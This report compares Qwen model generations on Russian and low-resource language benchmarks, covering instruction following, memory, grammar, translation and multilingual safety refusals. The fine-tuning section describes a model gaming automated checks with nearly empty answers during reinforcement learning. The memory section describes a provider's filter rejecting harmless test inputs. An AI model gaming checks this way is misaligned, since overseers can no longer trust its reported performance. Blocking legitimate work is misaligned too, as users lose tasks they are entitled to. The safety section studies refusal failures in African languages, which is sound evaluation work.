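The new tokenizer explains only a small part of the improvement. In a separate experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the MERA score from 56.0 to 57.4. Its main benefit was encoding text in fewer tokens. Qwen3.5's larger vocabulary may have made changing the tokenizer less necessary, though companies would still have reason to train the model further on Russian knowledge and conversation.

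### Instructions and tools

T-pro 2.0 also lost some of Qwen3's abilities. Tsymboi and colleagues found that, with reasoning off, it scored 0.693 on the Russian version of IFEval, down from 0.770 for the original Qwen3-32B. Its score on a Russian test of calling software functions fell from 54.0 to 47.5 percent.

These skills matter to T-Tech because more than 200 of its internal applications send requests to its models. Many companies like it must run models on their own machines because of rules on where data may be stored. Tsymboi and colleagues had people sort 2,500 faulty responses by their main error. In 37.9 percent of them, that error was breaking an instruction or a formatting rule, so the team retrained Qwen3-32B again to produce T-pro 2.1.

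Checking whether a model followed an instruction is harder in Russian than in English because Russian words have more grammatical forms. If a user asks for a text that mentions the word *книга* ("book") three times, a program that counts exact matches would miss *книги*, *книгу* and *книгой*, which are forms of the same word. The team wrote 54 sample constraints by hand and used language models to expand them to about 43,000, each with a program to check it.

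During reinforcement learning, the model soon began writing nearly empty answers that passed the checks. The team fixed this by penalising poor-quality answers that passed. They trained separate versions of the model for instructions, function calls and general conversation, then combined their parameters.

| Reasoning off | IFEval, Russian | Function calls, Russian | Function calls, English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
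| Qwen3-32B | 0.770 | 54.0% | 63.1% |
| T-pro 2.0 | 0.693 | 47.5% | 59.7% |
| T-pro 2.1, internal version | 0.799 | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 0.803 | 64.4% | 72.1% |

T-pro 2.1 performed about as well as a Qwen3 model with seven times as many parameters. According to the team, it costs 2.8 to 3.9 times less per token to run than the larger model.

All four models scored 6 to 12 points lower on function calls in Russian than in English. In T-Tech's own traffic, the Qwen3 models usually picked the right function but failed to fill in its arguments in Russian. Phone agents failed in a somewhat similar way when they searched for names in the wrong script. The gap on IFEval was much smaller, so a model can follow instructions well in Russian and still use tools poorly.

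The study doesn't include Qwen3.5, so it's unclear whether the new generation closed this gap. If it did, T-Tech's approach would help less.

### A memory test that Qwen3.5 couldn't take

Qwen3.5 has no score on a Russian test of long-term memory, though it nearly had one. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) describes 85 long Russian conversations between a user and an assistant. People wrote the user's lines, and the Russian model GigaChat wrote the replies. The conversations average about 340,000 characters and cover 12 to 85 separate days.

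The 1,543 questions are about what the user said earlier, such as "What do I like about my job?" Some require the model to notice that a fact has changed or that the user asked it to forget something. The team also made an English version, so a model's performance in Russian and English can be compared on the same questions.

For the main comparison, a model had to read a whole conversation at once, and the longest conversations take more than 400,000 tokens. The hosted models Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-Flash accept inputs of that length, but the provider's content filter rejected the test's inputs, so the team had to leave both models out.

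It is unclear what triggered the filter, since the team describes the conversations as free of offensive or threatening material. The hosted service failed, which isn't evidence of how well the models understand Russian, but the effect on a Russian user is the same as if the model had failed. Running the open weights would avoid the provider's filter, but the standard limit of 262,144 tokens is too short for the longest conversations.

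Among the models that completed the test, GPT-5.4 did best, with 83.6 percent in Russian and 84.0 percent in English. Llama 4 Maverick scored 48.4 and 50.8 percent. Different AI judges marked the two languages, so small gaps between the Russian and English scores aren't reliable. Still, the results suggest that for this task the choice of model matters much more than whether the language is Russian or English.

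### Fluency and switching languages

Most of these tests could miss awkward Russian, because they check only a letter, a number or a short fact. In one of MERA's unscored tasks, however, a model rewrites rude Russian text politely, and a program rates the fluency of the result from 0 to 1. The large Qwen3 model got 0.624, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 0.656 and Qwen3.6-27B got 0.645. This suggests a slight improvement between the generations, but a native speaker might disagree with the program's ratings.

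Like the Omni speech model, a text model can switch languages unprompted, for example by putting Chinese characters in a Russian sentence. In T-Tech's review of faulty responses, 5.0 percent had a problem with the choice of language as their main error. The rate among all responses, including correct ones, must be lower. The review covered several models without giving separate rates, so it doesn't show how often Qwen3 made this mistake, let alone Qwen3.5.

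## Evidence for languages with little text online

Alibaba named Hawaiian and Fijian as additions, but a limited search of research papers found no separate Qwen3.5 score for either of them or for any other Pacific language. It also found no Qwen3.5 scores for translation into Yoruba, Igbo or Zulu. Global PIQA includes Hawaiian and FLORES-200 includes Fijian, so anyone with the hardware could test the open weights on both languages.

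The most useful published evidence comes from a grammar test in 101 languages, which covers both generations of Qwen, and a safety test in African languages, which covers only Qwen3.5.

### Grammar in 101 languages

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests six families of models on MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one word form, and only one sentence is grammatical. One English pair is "the points system acts as a guide" and "the points system act as a guide". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

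The test covers only agreement, mostly between a subject and its verb. The model doesn't write anything, and it may not need to understand the sentence. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model can write or understand the language, but a score near 50 percent is a bad sign for both.

The table compares the post-trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which both use about 3 billion parameters per token. It groups languages by how much text they have in Common Crawl. The last column is calculated from the scores.

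| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 | Errors removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | 94.7% | 97.0% | 43% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 90.9% | 94.4% | 38% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 78.0% | 85.0% | 32% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 61.6% | 65.6% | 11% |

Qwen3.5 did better in every group. Languages with 10 million to 1 billion tokens gained the most points, and this is roughly the range where expanding to 201 languages should help. The bottom group gained 4 points, but its score is still closer to guessing than to a perfect score. This group includes dead languages such as Hittite and Gothic, and Indigenous languages of the Americas that have very little text anywhere.

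Post-training lowered Qwen3.5's scores less than those of most other models. Averaged over all 101 languages, the post-trained version scored 1.0 point below its base model, compared with drops of 2.2 points for Qwen3, 4.7 for Gemma 3 27B and 9.5 for Gemma 4 31B. In every language group, both Gemma base models outscored Qwen3.5's base model, but Qwen3.5 scored highest among the largest post-trained models of the six families. The prompt format may explain part of the difference between base and post-trained scores, because Chen and Jumelet gave base models plain text and post-trained models the same sentences inside a chat message.

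They also asked the models directly which of the two sentences was correct. Qwen3 scored 68.7 percent and Qwen3.5 scored 80.5 percent. The gain was larger than on the probability test, but these scores also depend on how well a model follows an instruction written in English.

### Languages missing from Qwen3's list

The averages mix languages that Qwen3 already supported with ones it didn't. The next table separates them for the same two post-trained models. Uyghur and Kyrgyz are probably newly added, judging by the Omni model's speech list. It is unclear whether Alibaba counts the languages in the second group among the 201.

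| Language | Sentence pairs | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Probably newly added** | | | | |
| Uyghur | 758 | 74.5% | 82.1% | +7.6 |
| Kyrgyz | 185 | 90.8% | 93.5% | +2.7 |
| **Not on Qwen3's list, status in Qwen3.5 unknown** | | | | |
| Komi-Zyrian (Russia) | 320 | 55.0% | 77.8% | +22.8 |
| Yakut (Russia) | 144 | 67.4% | 81.9% | +14.5 |
| Northern Sami (Nordic countries) | 2,536 | 64.2% | 77.6% | +13.4 |
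| Northern Kurdish | 544 | 76.5% | 88.6% | +12.1 |
| Wolof (Senegal) | 705 | 78.4% | 88.1% | +9.7 |
| Erzya (Russia) | 464 | 56.0% | 53.0% | −3.0 |
| **On Qwen3's list** | | | | |
| Faroese | 232 | 74.1% | 89.7% | +15.6 |
| Ligurian (Italy) | 254 | 69.3% | 77.6% | +8.3 |
| Welsh | 1,120 | 88.8% | 91.6% | +2.8 |
| **Ancient languages** | | | | |
| Ancient Hebrew | 983 | 81.2% | 92.0% | +10.8 |
| Classical Armenian | 1,623 | 67.0% | 76.3% | +9.3 |

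The gain in Uyghur is well beyond the sampling error of about 2 points, though the smaller Qwen3-14B had already scored 78.5 percent. The gain in Kyrgyz could be due to chance. Qwen3 got about nine in ten Kyrgyz pairs right even though Kyrgyz was not on its list of languages, perhaps because Kyrgyz is closely related to Kazakh, which was on the list.

These results don't show that Qwen3.5 improved in a language because Alibaba added it to the list. Faroese was already on Qwen3's list and gained twice as much as Uyghur. Classical Armenian and Ancient Hebrew also improved by about 10 points, though Alibaba is unlikely to have counted either as supported. Qwen3.5 was probably trained on more or better text in many languages, whether or not Alibaba added them to the list.

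Komi-Zyrian, a Uralic language of northern Russia, is the clearest case of a language that Qwen3 had barely learned. The post-trained Qwen3 models with published scores for it got between 52 and 57 percent, regardless of size. Qwen3.5's scores rose steadily with model size, from 55.3 percent for the 0.8B model to 71.2 for the 9B and 77.8 for the 35B. However, the four smaller base models all scored about 58 percent and only the 35B base model scored much higher, at 82.2, so the steady rise may partly reflect the format of the test.

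Another possible explanation is that Qwen3.5 had seen some of the sentences before. MultiBLiMP takes its original sentences from public collections of grammatically annotated text. In a language with so little other text online, a model trained on those collections could recognise the original sentence and prefer it to the altered copy.

The improvement also didn't extend to all of Russia's minority languages. Accuracy on Erzya, which is also Uralic, stayed close to what guessing would produce. Tatar and Bashkir, which Qwen3 supported, aren't in the test.

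The smaller Qwen3.5 models' losses in Marathi mathematics don't extend to grammar, where Qwen3-8B scored 86.7 percent and Qwen3.5-9B scored 87.2 percent. The newer model's basic Marathi doesn't seem to have worsened.

### From grammar to useful work

In Wolof, the grammar scores are a poor guide to usefulness. Qwen3-0.6B got 84.7 percent of the pairs right and Qwen3-14B got 78.6 percent, but the larger model did better on practical tasks. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) gives the 14B model an average score of 0.30 over its set of tests and the 0.6B model 0.15. Qwen3.5's gain of almost 10 points in Wolof grammar therefore doesn't mean that it can hold a conversation in the language.

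The same study retrained Qwen3 on Wolof, which raised the average score from 0.26 to 0.40 for the 8B model and from 0.30 to 0.43 for the 14B. The 0.6B model got slightly worse. These Qwen3 results could serve as a baseline for Qwen3.5. If Qwen3.5 learned much Wolof during pretraining, a model similar in size to the 8B should score well above 0.26 before retraining and gain less from it.

*Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026) tests models on minority languages of China, including Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. The tasks are harder than grammar tests and include answering questions about local culture, following instructions and translating passages. Qwen3-Max scored 14.8 on questions about Tibetan culture, compared with 48.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This score is a baseline for judging Qwen3.5 but does not show whether the new model has improved.

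There is even less evidence about writing. Ryu and colleagues tested summarisation in low-resource languages but didn't include Qwen3, so their results can't show whether the expansion helped.

### Testing a language with 457 sentences

Komi-Yazva, an endangered relative of Komi-Zyrian from the Perm region of Russia, has almost no text online. *A Komi-Yazva-Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (Parshakov, 2026) shows how to test models on a language like this. Parshakov tested ten models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B but not Qwen3.5.

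The material comes from a linguist's 1961 book of stories recorded from speakers. Parshakov digitised it and matched each sentence with its Russian translation. This gave 457 sentence pairs from 74 stories, averaging fewer than six words per sentence. That is far too little to train a translation system but enough for a small test.

The models translated each sentence into Russian with no examples in the prompt, with four, and with eight. Each example was another Komi-Yazva sentence with its Russian translation. Software picked the examples that shared the most short runs of letters with the sentence to be translated. Matching parts of words instead of whole words helps because Komi-Yazva words take many endings.

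Parshakov divided the stories into five groups and tested each group with examples taken only from the other four. Sentences within a story repeat names and phrases, so an example from the same story could have given away part of the answer.

He scored the translations mainly with chrF, which measures how many character sequences the output shares with a reference translation. It runs from 0 to 100 and gives some credit for the right word with the wrong ending. The table shows averages over all ten models. The last column is the number of edits per 100 reference words needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better.

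| Worked examples in the prompt | chrF | Edits needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 19.7 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 85.1 |
| 8 | 33.0 | 96.1 |

Four examples raised chrF by 12 points, and four more added only 1.4. By the edit measure, eight examples were worse than four and hardly better than none. The best number of examples therefore depends on the measure, but a few relevant ones clearly helped. A short list of translated sentences may therefore help a user more than knowing that Alibaba lists the language as supported.

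The choice of model mattered even more. Averaged over the three conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40.0, Qwen2.5-72B scored 21.9, and Qwen3-30B-A3B came last with 18.6. Both Qwen models returned a properly formatted answer for all 457 sentences, while Gemini averaged 436, so ranking the models by completed answers would have placed Qwen3-30B-A3B above Gemini.

Running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the same sentences would be a good test of the expansion. Qwen3's score is a baseline at a similar size, and the large gain in Komi-Zyrian grammar is a reason to expect improvement in a close relative. If the translation score barely moved, that would suggest Qwen3.5 had learned some word endings but not much vocabulary.

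The test would measure only how well a model understands Komi-Yazva, because the output is in Russian. Translating into Komi-Yazva would test writing, but somebody would have to judge the results, because the language has little standard spelling or vocabulary and a good translation could differ a lot from the one in the book. Parshakov had no expert speakers to rate even the Russian output, and he treats his automatic scores as a way to compare models, not as proof that any of them is ready for use.

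### Do refusals hold up in African languages?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with fraud, violence and other harm. Most of that work is in English, so a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in Igbo. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 543 harmful requests per language. Some were translated from an existing English set, some were adapted from that set to African settings, and others were new requests about African institutions and events.

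An AI judge classified each reply as a refusal, a harmful answer, or an off-target reply that was neither. The table gives the percentage of each for plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model. The figures for African languages are averages for Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba. Of these, only Swahili was on Qwen3's list.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Off target, English | Off target, African |
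|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.7 | 77.3 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.9 | 68.8 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 83.0 | 61.1 | 11.4 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| Average of 16 models | 78.1 | 62.7 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 6.1 | 20.1 |

By these figures, Qwen3.5's safety training held up fairly well in African languages. It refused less often, but off-target replies rather than harmful answers replaced most of the lost refusals. Its rate of harmful answers in these languages was the lowest of the six open-weight models compared. The study didn't include Qwen3, so it can't show whether the wider language coverage made any difference.

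The off-target replies are also indirect evidence about comprehension. They were almost four times as common in the African languages as in English, and the other models the team tested on harmless requests also went off target more often in those languages. The most likely reason is that the models didn't understand the request. A model may also refuse because it recognises one alarming word, without understanding the rest of the request, so a refusal doesn't prove comprehension.

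Better comprehension could make a model less safe. On one set of Amharic requests, Grok 4.3 went off target much less often than Grok 3 but gave slightly more harmful answers. If a later Qwen model understands more Yoruba, its developers will need to check that its refusals improve too.

Native speakers' labels were less reassuring than the AI judge's. For five models, none of them from Alibaba, three speakers of each language labelled the replies to 50 of the requests, and Akinode and colleagues used the majority label. The speakers counted 52.3 percent of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals and 25.7 percent as harmful, compared with the AI judge's 83.1 and 9.3 percent for the full set. The 50 requests may have been harder than average, but the judge and the speakers agreed on only 71.9 percent of the same GPT-5.2 replies. Qwen3.5's refusal rate of 77.3 percent may therefore also be an overestimate.

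In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) assessed which African languages have enough resources to be included in safety benchmarks. They considered the amount of text, the number of speakers, national AI policies and the scores of Gemma, Gemini, GPT and Llama models on ordinary language tasks. They didn't test refusals, and their results don't include a Qwen model.

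They class 15 languages as "fully ready", including all six in the table above. The label means that researchers can build a safety test in the language, whether or not models are safe in it. Wolof and Lingala are two categories lower, in a group of 33 that they call "emerging". Lingala is probably one of Qwen3.5's additions, so Alibaba may be listing languages in which nobody can yet properly check a model's refusals.

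### Why the scores are uncertain

A proper test needs native speakers to write or correct the questions and judge the answers, and such speakers can be hard to find. Akinode and colleagues hired two translators for each of seven African languages and left out less-resourced languages because they couldn't count on finding enough qualified people.

Machine translation is a poor substitute for these people. Ingimundarson and colleagues found that it had spoiled some of the Icelandic tests they checked, even though Icelandic has much better translation software than most low-resource languages. Akinode and colleagues couldn't use Google Translate for Yoruba because it doesn't reliably keep the marks above and below letters, and those marks can change a word's meaning.

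AI judges are cheap, but they tend to be less reliable in the same languages where the models they judge are less reliable. In the safety study, the judge, GPT-4.1, had 79.8 percent agreement with native speakers in Swahili, 69.5 in Hausa, 66.1 in Chichewa, 60.6 in Yoruba, 57.8 in Igbo and 57.0 in Amharic. Replacing it with Claude Opus 5 raised overall agreement only from 65.1 to 68.2 percent.

A European study, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026), at first seems to contradict this. It measured how closely AI judges' scores followed reference scores, with 1 being a perfect match. Small judges without special training averaged 0.60 in English, 0.47 in Spanish and 0.57 in Basque, although Basque has far less text than Spanish.

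One of the judges was Latxa, a model adapted to Basque, which scored 0.75 in Basque and only 0.27 in Spanish. If the averages cover the three small models that the team describes, the other two averaged about 0.64 in English, 0.57 in Spanish and 0.48 in Basque. The general-purpose judges therefore did worse in languages with fewer resources, and the judge adapted to Basque did much better in that language. Training the judges on examples in all three languages raised the averages to between 0.77 and 0.79, nearly closing the gap between languages. Few of the languages that Qwen3.5 added are likely to have a model like Latxa.

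Small tests can be enough to rank models. In the mathematics test by Enevoldsen and colleagues, 50 question templates gave almost the same ranking as all 100. But measuring a gain of a few points takes many more questions. MultiBLiMP has only 43 pairs in Komi-Permyak, another language of Russia, so a 10-point difference between two models there could easily be chance.

A low score can also have a cause other than language. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separated knowledge of a language from knowledge of a country. Native speakers wrote 100 questions about official statistics in Nigeria, such as the fertility rate. The team asked each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, and repeated the set for the United Kingdom and the United States.

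Eight models averaged 20 percent accuracy in English on questions about Nigeria and about 50 percent on questions about the other two countries. Accuracy in Yoruba was 9 points lower on the Nigerian questions and 22 to 24 points lower on the others. Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, so they mostly didn't know the Nigerian facts in any language.

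Afolabi and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B, but their design would also suit Qwen3.5. If more Yoruba text in pretraining improved Qwen3.5's Yoruba, its scores should rise most on the British and American questions, where it is more likely to know the answer already. A test with only Nigerian questions could miss the improvement.
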